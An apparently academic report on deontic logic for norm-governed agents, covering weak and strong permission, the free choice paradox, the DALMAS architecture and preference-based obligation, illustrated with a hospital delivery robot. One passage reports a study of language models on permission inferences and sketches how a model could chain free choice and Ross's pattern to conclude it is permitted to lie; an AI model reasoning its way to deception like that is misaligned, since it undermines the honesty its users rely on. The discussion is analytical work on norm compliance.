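Whether an action is permitted also depends on the semantics used to evaluate the rules. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, shows that three common semantics for rules with exceptions cannot capture weak permission when obligations conflict. One of them, grounded semantics, leaves two arguments that attack each other undecided, so a permission that requires one of them to have failed presumably remains undecided too. Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, propose a new semantics to support weak permission in such cases. Moving the park rules from one reasoning engine to another may therefore remove both of the ambulance's permissions.

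### The sterile corridor as an exception

The hospital's norms on the corridor become two rules, one without conditions:

- n1: ⇒O ¬Sterile
- n4: Urgent, Authorised ⇒P Sterile

In Case B the parcel is urgent and the nurse has given the authorisation, so both rules apply. If these were the only rules, the outcome would depend on the ranking:

| Ranking | Is the corridor forbidden? | Is it explicitly permitted? |
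|---|---|---|
| n4 above n1 | no | yes |
| none | no | no |
| n1 above n4 | yes | no |

Without a ranking, n4 blocks the prohibition and n1 blocks the explicit permission. The robot could then enter, but only on a weak permission. A designer who intends n4 as an exception should therefore add the ranking n4 > n1.

The robot's reason to use the corridor comes from n3, which requires delivery within 5 minutes, and n2, which forbids squeezing past the patient. Permission alone does not give it a reason. A rule's conclusion in this logic cannot contain "or", so a designer cannot write that n3 requires squeezing past (S) or using the corridor (Q). But a rule's conditions can include obligations, so the designer can add a rule that if the robot ought to deliver within 5 minutes and ought not to squeeze past the patient, it ought to use the corridor.

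In Case B, the robot ought to deliver fast, by n3, and ought not to squeeze past, by n2. The bridge therefore applies and supports an obligation to use the corridor. Only n1 opposes that obligation, and the permission rule, n4, outranks n1, so the robot ought to use the corridor. The permission rule removes the opposition from n1 but could not have produced the obligation itself.

In Case C there is no authorisation, so n4 doesn't apply. The bridge and n1 now conflict, and neither is ranked above the other, as with the two rules at the park gate, so using the corridor is weakly permitted. But the robot would still violate n1 by using it. A robot that treated every weak permission as proof of compliance would miss this violation.

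### The free choice puzzle

Suppose a nurse tells the robot, "You may wait or go by the lobby." Most people would understand that it may wait, that it may go by the lobby, and that the choice is the robot's. Von Wright described this reading in 1968, with the example "you may work or relax", and the philosopher Hans Kamp took it up in 1973. As a principle it is:

P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq)

where ∨ is "or". Standard deontic logic doesn't contain this principle, and Case A shows why. Since the robot waits in one of the ideal worlds, "the robot waits or uses the sterile corridor" is true in that world and therefore permitted. But it uses the corridor in none of them. On this semantics, permission for "A or B" guarantees only that at least one of the two is permitted.

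Adding the principle as an axiom is disastrous, as Governatori and Rotolo show in four steps:

1. p → (p ∨ q). This is ordinary logic.
2. Pp → P(p ∨ q). Whatever follows from something permitted is permitted.
3. Pp → (Pp ∧ Pq). This applies free choice to step 2.
4. Pp → Pq.

Suppose that permission to do one thing implies permission to do that thing or any other, and that permission to do one thing or another implies permission to do each. Then if the robot may wait, it may also squeeze past the patient. The same reasoning applies to any action, so a single permission makes everything permitted and nothing obligatory. In an example from the literature, if you may order soup, you have no obligation to pay the bill. The proof doesn't rely on defining a permitted action as one you have no obligation to avoid, so changing that definition isn't enough to block it.

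Step 2 already sounds wrong in English. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) gives the example of a child who may eat an apple. By step 2, the child may eat an apple or drink alcohol. Logicians call this Ross's paradox, after the legal theorist Alf Ross. The conclusion probably sounds wrong because we take it to offer a free choice between the two. If it meant only that at least one of them is allowed, it would be true and harmless.

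The main repairs give up different parts of the derivation. One gives permission a stronger meaning. Let d be the statement that all norms are met. Weak permission for p means that p and d can be true together. Strong permission, on this definition, means that p necessarily implies d, so every way of doing p is acceptable. Free choice then follows, because if every way of doing A or B is acceptable, so is every way of doing A. Step 2 fails because p can be acceptable when q is not.

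Hardly anything is permitted in this sense. If the robot may go by the lobby, it may also go by the lobby and knock over a visitor, since that is one way of going by the lobby. To avoid this absurdity, we would have to deny that the robot may go by the lobby at all, or describe the permitted action in enough detail to rule out every bad way of doing it.

*Free choice permission is strong permission* (Asher and Bonevac, 2005) softens the definition by replacing "necessarily" with a defeasible conditional. Doing p is then permitted if it normally brings no sanction, and free choice inferences have exceptions too. Governatori and Rotolo approve of the idea but object that the logic treats equivalent sentences differently, such as "it is obligatory not to lead a trump" and "it is forbidden to lead a trump" in a card game.

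Their own repair drops step 2 and restricts free choice. An agent may infer a strong permission for each alternative that no norm forbids. In their example, a dinner guest may eat or talk, but may not talk while eating. Unrestricted free choice permits each action, so a guest who starts eating is both permitted and forbidden to talk. Under the restriction, a guest who is eating has permission to eat but not to talk.

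They also explain why abandoning free choice would not work. Suppose a shop lets online customers whose clothes don't fit either exchange them or keep them and take a refund of 10. Customers who are permitted to exchange an item, and do so, must return the original packaging. That duty depends on the individual permission to exchange, which a program can derive from "exchange or refund" with the guarded version of free choice but not without any form of it. The guarded version has a flaw, since an explicit permission for a tautology ("you may eat or not eat") would turn every weak permission into a strong one, but a designer can exclude such permissions.

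In *A pragmatic solution for the paradox of free choice permission*, Schulz (2005) argues that listeners draw the inference because they assume that the speaker follows the usual maxims of cooperative conversation and knows which actions are permitted. Roughly, a nurse who knew that only the lobby was allowed would have said "the lobby". On this account, free choice belongs in the part of the robot that interprets people's instructions, and it is only as reliable as the speaker's knowledge. A nurse who doesn't know that the lobby is closed may offer it in good faith. The guard is a sensible precaution for a robot about to act on either theory, and it requires only a compliance check on each alternative.

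The puzzle also arises when language models, rather than hand-written logic, reason about permissions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 20 problems for each of ten patterns of inference. The models followed everyday judgement fairly well on free choice, accepting that someone who may have cake or fruit may have cake. On Ross's pattern, which includes the inference from "you are obliged to tell the truth" to "you are obliged to tell the truth or lie", every model agreed with everyday judgement less than half the time.

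A model that accepted both patterns could combine them. It could reason that if it is obliged to tell the truth or lie, then it is permitted to tell the truth or lie, and so, by free choice, it is permitted to lie. The experiment tested each pattern separately, so it doesn't show that any model would combine them in practice. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

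### Ensuring a result and leaving it possible

Permissions often refer to results, as in "you may take any route that doesn't disturb the patients", but whether a patient wakes up also depends on what other people do. Shi therefore distinguishes actions that ensure a result, whatever others do, from actions that admit it, or leave it possible. With a single agent and no chance, any action that admits a result also ensures it.

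Each can combine with "some" or "every", which gives four permissions. Shi calls them weak and strong, but here the words concern how many actions the permission covers:

| Permission | Condition |
|---|---|
| weak, to ensure | some permitted action ensures the result |
| weak, to admit | some permitted action admits the result |
| strong, to ensure | every action that ensures the result is permitted |
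| strong, to admit | every action that admits the result is permitted |

Shi proves that none of the four can be defined from the others, so a formal language that lacks one of them cannot express it indirectly.

Shi's example is a new factory on a river. A factory upstream may dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the daily total exceeds 100 grams. If the new factory dumps 20 grams, the total is at most 80, so the fish are sure to survive. If it dumps 60, they survive only if the other factory dumps no more than 40. So dumping 60 grams leaves their survival possible but doesn't ensure it.

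Suppose the city permits the new factory to dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". This covers up to 40 grams if it is a strong permission to ensure, and up to 100 grams if it is a strong permission to admit. A factory that relied on the second reading could dump 100 grams, but the fish would then survive only if its neighbour dumped nothing.

The weak permissions also differ. If a contract obliges the factory to dump at least 30 grams, the factory can still ensure the fish's survival by a permitted action, such as dumping 35 grams. If the contract requires at least 50, no permitted amount ensures their survival. Dumping 50 grams still admits it, so whether the factory can save the fish by a permitted action depends on what its neighbour does.

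Shi concludes that on the "ensure" reading the factory should not dump more than 40 grams. But the definition of strong permission to ensure does not imply this, because it requires only that every amount up to 40 grams be permitted, which would also be true if every amount were permitted. In Shi's models each action is either permitted or not, so the designer has already decided whether larger amounts are permitted. In a real regulation that only grants permissions, 70 grams would be unregulated.

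### When the norms are silent

An agent may treat an unregulated action as permitted if its default is permissive, because weak permission, the absence of a prohibition, is then enough to act on. If the default is prohibitive, the agent needs strong permission, which is a norm that explicitly permits the action.

Case A makes the prohibitive default look unworkable. The robot must take one of four options. Two are already forbidden, and no norm mentions the other two, waiting and the lobby, so they lack strong permission and the default would forbid them as well. This would create a conflict where the hospital's norms contain none. To prevent it, the hospital would have to explicitly permit at least one option in every situation the robot could meet, and keep adding permissions as new situations arose. People don't live by such a default either, since most of what they do in a day is permitted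 only in the sense that nobody has forbidden it.

But a missing prohibition may simply mean that nobody thought of the action. Suppose that in Case C the door to an operating theatre stands open, and that a route through it takes 3 minutes and passes nobody within a metre. None of n1 to n4 forbids it. The robot's other options all violate a norm, so the theatre is now its only compliant option, and a program that searches for compliant actions will find it. The stricter the written norms are, the more they push a permissive agent towards whatever their authors overlooked. The errors are also unequal in many cases, since a robot that wrongly waits can often make up for it later, while contaminating an operating theatre may be irreversible. (An urgent parcel is an exception, because waiting may be the irreversible mistake.)

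Neither default has to apply to everything an agent does. Governatori and colleagues formalise a section of an Australian credit law that forbids people to engage in credit activities but permits licence holders to do so, and they rank the permission above the prohibition. These ordinary rules create a prohibitive default for one kind of activity. A hospital could likewise forbid its robot to enter any room and explicitly permit the ones on a list, while leaving it free to choose its path across the lobby. The robot would then be forbidden to enter an unlisted operating theatre, even though no rule specifically mentions operating theatres.

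How the rules are written also determines what happens when information is missing. In this logic, a rule applies only if its conditions are among the recorded facts. If the pollution sensor fails, the city's weekend ban on cars doesn't apply, and driving becomes weakly permitted. If the nurse's message doesn't arrive, n4 doesn't apply, and the corridor stays forbidden. So if a designer makes the prohibition unconditional and puts the conditions on the permission, the robot will stay out of the corridor when it lacks information, though some deliveries will be late.

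## Choosing among several permitted actions

In Case A, the norms permit the hospital robot two options, waiting (W) and the lobby (L), and give no reason to prefer either. To act, the robot needs an ordering of the permitted actions or a selection rule that works without one. A designer can give the robot preferences that are separate from the norms, or write norms that list permissions in order of preference, but only the first method selects an action.

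### Norms and preferences kept apart

Odelstad and Boman (2004), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, describe an architecture called DALMAS, short for "deontic-action-logic based multi-agent system". They took the idea from economics, where a consumer maximises utility within limits set by norms. The agents take turns. In the simplest version, an agent ω that has to move in a state s selects its action as follows:

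1. *Feasible actions.* 𝒜(ω, s) is the set of actions that the agent can perform.
2. *Deontic structure.* The norms remove the forbidden actions from that set. What remains is Δ(ω, s), the set of permitted actions.
3. *Preference structure.* Π(ω, s) ranks the feasible actions by how good the resulting states are for the agent. In symbols, x ≿ y means that x is at least as good as y.
4. *Choice set.* Γ(ω, s) contains the best of the permitted actions: Γ(ω, s) = {x ∈ Δ(ω, s) : x ≿ y for every y ∈ Δ(ω, s)}.
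5. *Tie-breaking.* If several actions are equally good, a separate function γ picks one of them.

The ranking has to be transitive, and complete in the sense that any two actions can be compared. Each action leads from a given state to exactly one next state, so the agent knows what every option will bring about. These are strong assumptions, and Odelstad and Boman call their systems idealised.

In DALMAS, every feasible action counts as permitted until a norm eliminates it, so permission is weak permission. A norm that only grants permission therefore has no effect on Δ. For example, n4 permits using the sterile corridor for an urgent and authorised parcel, but adding it as a separate norm would not suspend n1. The hospital's designer would have to write the exception into the condition of n1, which would then forbid using the corridor unless the parcel is urgent and a nurse has authorised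 it.

### How a norm removes an action

A DALMAS norm pairs a condition on the current state with a "normative position", a notion that Stig Kanger introduced and Lars Lindahl developed. With regard to any fact, such as whether a door is open, an agent may or may not be permitted to bring the fact about, to bring about its opposite, and to leave things as they are. At least one of the three must be permitted, which leaves seven combinations. Odelstad and Boman turn each into an instruction for deleting actions:

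| Position with regard to "the door is open" | Actions that the norm removes |
|---|---|
| may open it, close it or leave it | none |
| may open it or leave it | those that close it |
| may open it or close it, but not leave it | those that leave it as it was |
| may close it or leave it | those that open it |
| must see to it that it is open | those after which it is closed |
| must leave it as it is | those that open or close it |
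| must see to it that it is closed | those after which it is open |

The running example is a team of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west. Each robot's protected area consists of its own square and the eight around it, and the norms restrict how far the areas of two robots may overlap.

Suppose that one robot stands immediately to the west of another. Their areas overlap in six squares, and the norms sort the western robot's moves like this:

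| Move | Overlap afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| east, onto the other robot | 9 squares | removed, because no robot may ever cause an overlap of nine |
| west, directly away | 3 squares | removed, because a robot that overlaps by six must keep an overlap of at least four |
| north | 4 squares | permitted |
| south | 4 squares | permitted |

Odelstad and Boman leave the utility function open, so suppose the robot prefers whichever square holds the most waste, and that there are 8 units to the west, 5 to the south and 3 to the north. It would like to go west, but that move is no longer available, and it goes south. If the north also held 5 units, both moves would be in the choice set and the tie-breaking function would have to pick one. (Forcing a robot to stay close to its neighbour seems a strange norm. Odelstad and Boman say that they care about the form of the norms and not about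 whether they are sensible.)

Working through the moves in this way also exposes mistakes in the norms. One norm forbids a robot whose area overlaps another's by four squares from making a move that reduces the overlap to three. Two robots overlap by four squares only when they are diagonal neighbours, and a single move from there changes the overlap to six or two, so the norm never rules out a move.

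A more serious problem arises when a robot is in a corner of the grid, where it has only two feasible moves. If other robots occupy both destination squares, the norms rule out both moves, so Δ and the choice set are empty. In the formal definition, however, γ assigns an action to every set of actions, including the empty one. If we read this definition literally, the system would return a forbidden action.

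### A preference for speed

For the hospital robot, the designer might rank the options by journey time. Squeezing past the patient (Q) then comes first, followed by the sterile corridor (S), the lobby and waiting. The ranking stays the same in all three cases, and the norms do the rest:

| Case | Permitted actions | Choice set |
|---|---|---|
| A: routine parcel | W, L | L |
| B: urgent, authorised | S | S |
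| C: urgent, not authorised | none | empty |

In Case A the robot takes the lobby, which follows from the norms together with the designer's decision that time matters. In Case B the ranking has no effect because there is nothing left to rank.

The robot can rank the actions first, then check them against the norms in order of preference and stop at the first one that complies. In Case A it would reject Q, then S, and accept L without checking W. If there are no ties, this always gives the same result as filtering first, and it saves time when compliance checks are slow. The robot must continue down the list after a rejection, because if it checked only its favourite, Q, it would have no action to take.

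Later work on DALMAS has not settled what to do in Case C. *jDALMAS* (Hjelmblom and Odelstad, 2009) presents a Java library that connects to an earlier implementation of the architecture in the logic programming language Prolog. A designer supplies the agents, actions, norms and preferences, and the Prolog server computes the next move. If the norms prohibit every feasible action, the run fails. Hjelmblom and Odelstad consider letting the agent do nothing instead, but point out that doing nothing would then always be permitted, even where a norm prohibits it. This matters for the hospital robot, because doing nothing in Case C means waiting, which makes an urgent parcel late.

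Hjelmblom (2014), in *Instrumentalization of Norm-Regulated Transition System Situations*, generalises the method to any system in which one agent at a time acts and each action has a definite result. In one demonstration, men and women move between three rooms under a norm forbidding any action that leaves a man and a woman alone together. A woman who would rather go left than stay has to stay if going left would leave her alone with a man. The norm also stops her from leaving a room if that would leave a man and a woman alone in it. The framework doesn't specify what a system should do when every action is prohibited, which Hjelmblom says depends heavily on the application.

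He also reports that, in the worst case, the time to test one norm is roughly proportional to n^ν, where n is the number of agents and ν is the number of agents the norm mentions. With 100 robots, a norm about pairs requires about 10,000 tests, and a norm about triples requires about a million. This could be an obstacle in a warehouse, though not for one robot in a corridor.

### Ranking the permissions themselves

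In DALMAS the order comes from outside the norms. Governatori and colleagues, whose defeasible rules can lose to other rules, put an order inside them. They introduce an operator, ⊙, that lists permissions from most to least preferred. A rule for the hospital might read:

Routine ⇒P Lobby ⊙ Wait

For a routine parcel, the robot may go by the lobby or, failing that, wait. Governatori and colleagues explain that the program derives the second permission when the opposite of the first is obligatory. If the hospital closes the lobby to robots, the robot ought not to use it, and the program derives permission to wait. If the robot may go by the lobby and doesn't, its inaction does not activate the second permission, because an agent can't violate a permission.

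The formal conditions are slightly weaker than this explanation. To derive the second permission in a sequence, the program has to establish that:

1. the conditions of the rule hold;
2. the first action is not explicitly permitted;
3. every applicable obligation rule against the second action ranks below some applicable rule for it.

The second condition can be met without a prohibition. Suppose one rule permits the lobby, another forbids it, and nobody has ranked them. As with n1 and an unranked n4, the lobby is then neither explicitly permitted nor forbidden. The program then derives explicit permission to wait, while the lobby is only weakly permitted. A robot that acted only on explicit permissions would wait, even though no prohibition on the lobby was in force.

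Their legal example is the US Copyright Act. A copyright owner whose work somebody has infringed can recover actual damages and profits. At any time before final judgment, the owner may instead elect statutory damages, which the court sets between $750 and $30,000 for each work. Governatori and colleagues write this as:

Infringement, BeforeJudgment ⇒P ActualDamages ⊙ StatutoryDamages

The proof conditions don't preserve the choice the Act gives the owner, though the order seems natural because actual damages are the default. As long as the owner may recover actual damages, the program derives no explicit permission to recover statutory damages, even if the owner has elected them. Statutory damages remain weakly permitted because nothing forbids them. But if a further rule obliges the infringer to pay whatever the owner is permitted to recover, that rule needs an explicit permission to apply.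 The sequence better fits a law that provided for statutory damages if actual damages were barred.

Another of their examples is a public employer that may favour disabled men or, as a second option, non-disabled women, when it cannot do both. The second permission takes over if the law bars the disabled applicant because of a criminal conviction and, according to Governatori and colleagues, also if he withdraws his application. The proof conditions alone don't produce the second result, because a withdrawal is a fact, not an obligation to reject him. A designer would have to add a rule that derives that obligation from the withdrawal. The robot needs a similar rule. If a fallen cabinet blocks the lobby, the first permission still holds, and the program won't move on to waiting until somebody has written a rule that a robot ought not to enter a blocked lobby.

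The sequence derives a permission but does not select an action. In Case A, it derives that the robot may go through the lobby. The logic does not imply that the robot will do so, and waiting is still weakly permitted. A designer could add the instruction "perform the first action for which the program derives an explicit permission", and the robot would then go through the lobby. But this instruction is a decision algorithm that uses the logic, not part of the logic itself.

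Sequences at least take little computing time, which stays linear in the size of the rule set. That size is the number of rules plus the number of times that statements occur in them. Whenever the program settles a statement, it deletes the statement from the rules, so the deletions cannot outnumber the occurrences. Adding a third route to the hospital's sequence would add one occurrence.

The choice between the two methods depends partly on who ought to decide the order. A hospital may have a view about routes that engineers should not be able to change by adjusting a utility function. A sequence lets the hospital record that view among the norms. A preference ranking is better when the order depends on quantities, such as minutes or units of waste, because no rule could list every combination.

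### When no action is best

DALMAS requires a complete ranking, which is hard to provide when more than one thing matters. Suppose that the hospital also wants to conserve the robot's battery. Going through the lobby takes 6 minutes and uses 3% of the charge, while waiting takes 10 minutes and uses 1%. Unless someone has specified how many minutes a percentage point of charge is worth, neither option is at least as good as the other.

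The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for such cases in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). An action is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative is better. When the ranking is complete, the two standards pick out the same actions. Here the ranking is incomplete, and W and L are both maximal but neither is optimal.

The choice set of DALMAS contains the optimal actions. If the designer dropped the requirement of completeness and kept the definition, the choice set in Case A would be empty. The robot would come to a halt between two perfectly acceptable routes, much like Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks, and its log would look as if its norms had prohibited everything. The repair is to define the choice set by the weaker standard:

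Γ(ω, s) = {x ∈ Δ(ω, s) : there is no y ∈ Δ(ω, s) that is strictly better than x}

If at least one action is permitted, the number of actions is finite and the "strictly better" relation has no cycles, this set has at least one member. It can still exclude some permitted actions. Suppose a longer way through the lobby, L*, takes 7 minutes and uses 4% of the charge. L is faster and uses less charge, so L* is excluded, and W and L remain.

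Incomparable options differ from tied ones in how a small improvement affects the choice. If W and L were equally good and the patient moved after 9 minutes instead of 10, W would become the better choice. If they are incomparable, the same improvement doesn't settle the choice, since W is still slower and still uses less battery. A designer can leave a tie to chance because the options are equally good. When options are incomparable, the choice matters, and an arbitrary selection may hide that nobody has decided how much battery a minute is worth.

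### Picking, settling for enough, and doing more than is required

*Picking and Choosing* (Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, 1977) distinguishes choosing, which is selecting an option because one prefers it, from picking, which is selecting without a preference, as when a shopper takes one of several identical tins from a shelf. People pick all the time without difficulty, and an autonomous agent must be able to do the same.

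The function γ in DALMAS depends only on the set of actions it receives, so it always returns the same member of the same set. This makes the robot's behaviour reproducible, which is useful to an auditor, but it may also make it lopsided. If γ always returned W from the set {W, L}, every routine parcel for that ward would be four minutes late. Two robots with the same γ that meet in a doorway may also keep stepping aside in the same direction. A coin toss would avoid both problems, and the robot could log the result so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened.

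The least demanding rule is to pick at random from the permitted actions. It needs no ranking or other input from the designer, and it never violates a norm as long as some action complies. In Case A, it would leave the robot standing behind the patient half the time, which seems a poor use of the robot's information that the lobby is quicker.

Satisficing makes some use of it. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term in the 1950s for a search that stops at the first option that is good enough. The designer supplies a threshold, and the outcome depends on it and sometimes on the order of the search:

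| Threshold for a routine parcel | Result in Case A |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | W or L, whichever the robot examines first |
| 8 minutes | L |
| 5 minutes | none of the permitted actions is good enough |

A threshold saves time when there are thousands of possible paths across a lobby, because the robot can stop at the first path that meets it, whereas a maximiser has to compare them all or prove that it needn't. But the threshold is not a norm, so when no permitted action meets it, as in the last row, the robot should lower the threshold rather than consider forbidden actions such as taking the sterile corridor, even though that route would get the parcel there in 2 minutes.

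The gap between W and L also has a moral reading. In *Making Room for Going Beyond the Call* (1996), the philosopher Paul McNamara argued that deontic logic needs a way to express the least an agent can do and still meet its obligations. An action goes beyond the call of duty if it is permitted and better than that minimum. Standard deontic logic cannot express this because it treats all permitted actions alike. If earlier delivery is better for the ward, waiting is the least the robot can do in Case A, and going by the lobby is more than the norms require.

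This describes the options well, but it doesn't tell the robot which to take. Going beyond duty is optional by definition, so an agent that always did the minimum would do nothing wrong. Whether the robot does more depends on its preferences, so two robots with the same norms can behave differently. One that minimises journey time will go beyond duty whenever it can, without any notion of duty, while one that minimises battery use will do only the minimum. People who ask for a machine that "follows the rules" probably aren't thinking of one that does only what they require.

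### The objection that logic is only a filter

A sceptic may say that if preference selects the action, the deontic logic is only a filter and could be replaced by a list of banned actions. On this view, the interesting part of the decision happens in Π, which is ordinary decision theory.

This is right as a description of Case A, but the filter provides a guarantee that the preferences cannot. The choice set is by definition a subset of the permitted actions, whatever the preference ranking, even if an engineer got the ranking wrong or a machine learned it from bad data. As long as the tie-breaking function returns a member of the set it receives, the robot will not perform an action that its norms prohibit.

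Compare a robot that has a single score and no filter. Suppose it minimises minutes and treats each violation as costing 4 extra minutes. In Case A, squeezing past the patient scores 1 + 4 = 5, and the lobby scores 6. The robot squeezes past. Raising the cost of a violation to 20 minutes corrects this, but only until the day when the lobby is crowded, the patient is slow, and both permitted options take more than 21 minutes. With a filter, no amount of time saved can buy a violation. (Weighing violations against each other is a different matter when every action violates something.)

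Keeping the filter separate also lets different people be responsible for the two parts. The hospital's infection-control team can maintain n1 without knowing how the engineers rank routes, and the engineers can retune the ranking without asking the team to check the norms again. Some applications need only the filter. Hjelmblom and Odelstad suggest using such systems for decision support, where the program removes the prohibited options and a person chooses from the rest. The 2014 framework can likewise serve as a lookup service that returns the actions permitted for an agent in a given state.

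A list of banned actions would not replace the logic either. The corridor is banned in Case A but is the only option in Case B, so the list would have to change with the facts, and the logic is meant to determine how.

The guarantee has limits, and these are the strongest grounds for scepticism. It covers only the norms as written and the facts as the robot believes them to be. If the robot mistakes an urgent parcel for a routine one, it will choose the best action from the wrong set of permitted actions. Optimising also makes gaps in the norms more dangerous. If the fastest permitted route should have been forbidden, an optimising robot will take it every time, whereas a robot that picked at random would take it occasionally.

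Odelstad and Boman acknowledge that agents in a norm-regulated DALMAS can't break the norms, which work like the rules that make up a game. This is a drawback for the hospital robot, because n1 keeps it out of the sterile corridor even in Case C, when going in might be the lesser evil. To represent norms that agents can break, Odelstad and Boman suggest making the violation a feasible action with a consequence, for instance that other agents acquire the right to punish it. But then the choice between obeying and breaking the norm again depends on the agent's preferences, so compliance is no longer guaranteed.

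### Permitted steps that add up badly

A filter that checks one action at a time can permit every step of a sequence that nobody would have permitted as a whole. One of the demonstrations included with jDALMAS has two agents, chroma and forma. Each is either black or white, and either a circle or a square. On its turn, an agent must change its colour or its form. Chroma prefers to change colour, and forma prefers to change form. The only norm forbids an agent to make the two identical.

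Start with chroma as a black circle and forma as a white square, with chroma to move. The definitions then produce the following run:

1. Chroma changes colour, as it prefers, and becomes a white circle.
2. Forma would like to change form, but would then be a white circle too. The norm removes that option, so forma changes colour and becomes a black square.
3. Chroma changes colour again and becomes a black circle.
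4. Forma again cannot change form, since it would become a black circle. It changes colour and is a white square once more.

The agents are back where they started, and the cycle repeats forever. Each agent always took the permitted action that was best for it, yet chroma always gets the result it prefers and forma never does. If forma moves first, the roles reverse. The norm applies equally to both agents, and the inequality comes entirely from the order of turns.

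A norm requiring forma to change its form at least once in every ten turns would apply too late to prevent this. A single state, as described so far, doesn't record earlier turns, but Odelstad and Boman show how to include them by treating a state as the current condition together with the list of conditions that came before it. On forma's tenth turn, the new norm then rules out changing colour and the old one rules out changing form, so forma has no permitted action. Chroma would have had to change its own form on an earlier turn to leave forma an option, but a filter that checks one step at a time doesn't take later turns into account, even when its states include the past.

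Recording the past can also mean distinguishing a very large number of histories. If the hospital robot makes 20 deliveries a day and takes one of four routes each time, there are over a trillion possible histories for a single day. The designer usually needs far less than the full record. For a norm that allows at most ten trips through the lobby per day, a counter is enough.

Incomplete preferences can also lead to a bad sequence of choices. Suppose the robot has chosen L and then compares it only with W. Neither is better, and it happens to switch to W. It then compares W with L*, the longer way through the lobby. Again neither is better, since L* is faster and W uses less charge, and it switches to L*. L* is slower than L and uses more battery, although neither switch was to a worse option. The robot would have avoided this by comparing all three routes at once or by remembering the options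 it had given up.

A method has to examine whole sequences of moves to detect such problems in advance. In a DALMAS with a fixed turn order and a deterministic tie-breaking function, the initial situation determines the entire run, so a designer can simulate it. Simulating four moves is enough to reveal the cycle of chroma and forma. The simulation is reliable only if the designer knows every agent's preferences and nothing else interferes, which is realistic for a demonstration but much less so for a hospital. If the agent instead picks at random between two options at each step, there are over a million possible runs after 20 steps.

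Some logics attach permission to a whole course of action, and Hjelmblom contrasts two of them. In dynamic deontic logic, whether an action is permitted depends only on the state in which it ends. In Ron van der Meyden's dynamic logic of permission, the intermediate states also count, so a route through a forbidden room can be forbidden even if it ends in the right place. The model checker of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also examines whole runs of a controller, and agent programs such as Nu-BDI rank complete plans.

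A designer can also judge norms by the runs they produce. Odelstad and Boman propose that a system of cooperating agents could try different sets of norms, score the resulting runs and keep the best set. They add that the score could include fairness as well as efficiency. Hjelmblom's *Offline Evolution of Normative Systems* pursues this idea, using a genetic algorithm to evolve the norms for a DALMAS before the system goes into service. A score that included fairness would penalise the norm that keeps forma from ever changing its form. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give fairness, much as somebody had to decide that minutes count for the hospital robot.

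## Obligations defined by the value of outcomes

The methods described so far start with norms and use a preference to select among the actions those norms permit. Another family of logics starts with the preference, ranking outcomes from better to worse, and defines an obligation as whatever the best outcomes have in common. This looks promising for a robot that must choose between waiting (W) and the lobby (L), because a ranking may settle what n1 to n4 leave open.

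### Ranking possible worlds

The logician Bengt Hansson published the classic version in 1969. He ranked all the possible worlds by how good they are, and he made obligation conditional. O(B/A) means "B is obligatory, given A", and Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, gives the truth conditions:

- O(B/A) is true if B holds in all the best worlds in which A holds.
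- P(B/A) is true if B holds in at least one of them.

Suppose the hospital ranks the worlds with a routine parcel so that the lobby comes first, then waiting, then the two options that violate a norm. Given a routine parcel, the robot ought to go by the lobby. If the lobby is also closed, the best remaining worlds are those in which it waits, so it ought to wait. The added condition changes the obligation, which can't happen in standard deontic logic because O(A → B) implies O((A and C) → B) for any C.

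"Best" can mean optimal (at least as good as every alternative) or maximal (no alternative is better), in Sen's terms. If W and L are incomparable because battery use matters too, no world is optimal, so every statement trivially holds in all the optimal worlds. It follows that the robot ought to wait and ought not to wait, and that nothing is permitted. If "best" means maximal, both W and L are permitted. Parent found both definitions in the literature, often without a clear distinction between them.

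There may be no maximal world either if the ranking is circular. Suppose three members of a hospital committee rank the lobby (L), waiting (W) and the sterile corridor (S), and the majority decides each comparison. From best to worst, their rankings are W, L, S; L, S, W; and S, W, L. The majority then prefers W to L, L to S and S to W, so every option is worse than some other. Parent describes a repair that treats x as at least as good as y if a chain of comparisons leads from x to y. All three options then tie, so the robot may use the sterile corridor, which the committee probably did not intend.

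A logician can also define obligations without assuming a best world. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, shows that obligations can then conflict, and that a complete and transitive ranking of worlds gives standard deontic logic again. Spohn (1975), in *An analysis of Hansson's dyadic deontic logic*, proves that the most interesting of Hansson's systems is decidable, and that the ranking need not compare every pair of worlds.

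However, ranking worlds doesn't solve the gambler's problem from the beginning of this report, because the agent may reach the best worlds only by luck. Judea Pearl and John Horty offered different remedies.

### Pearl's expected utilities

In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, Pearl (1993) takes "you ought to do A if C" to mean that if you observe, believe or know C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing A. He applies this only to prudential advice about avoiding danger, and leaves aside what morality or other people require. The hospital would therefore have to convert n1 to n4 into utilities before its robot could use the method.

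People rarely know exact probabilities, so Pearl works with orders of magnitude. One integer measures how surprising a world would be, with 0 for a serious possibility, and another measures how good or bad it would be. Each unit of surprise cancels one unit of utility. In his example, being caught in the rain without an umbrella has utility −1 and everything else has 0. Rain from a cloudy sky has surprise 0, and rain from a clear sky has surprise 1. When it is cloudy, taking an umbrella scores 0 and leaving it to chance whether you have one scores −1, so you ought to take one. When it is clear, the surprise of 1 cancels the utility of −1, so both options score 0 and you are no longer obliged to take an umbrella.

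The same calculation implies that if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella, you ought to stop the rain. Pearl calls this advice useless and attributes it to missing information about what the agent can control. He would add that information to a causal model of the situation.

The causal model also distinguishes observing from acting. A robot in a dark room ought to push the light switch up, because that normally turns the light on. If it then finds the switch already up, the switch must be abnormal, and the robot ought to push it down. Ranking light above darkness cannot explain this reversal without knowledge of how switches work.

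Pearl's test does not always yield a single action, though, because it compares an action with leaving things to chance rather than with the best alternative. In Case A, the parcel is routine. If each violation has a utility of −1 and everything else 0, and all four routes are serious possibilities until the robot decides, then waiting and going by the lobby each score 0, while leaving the matter to chance scores −1. So the robot ought to wait and ought to go by the lobby, although it can't do both.

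### Horty's dominance theory

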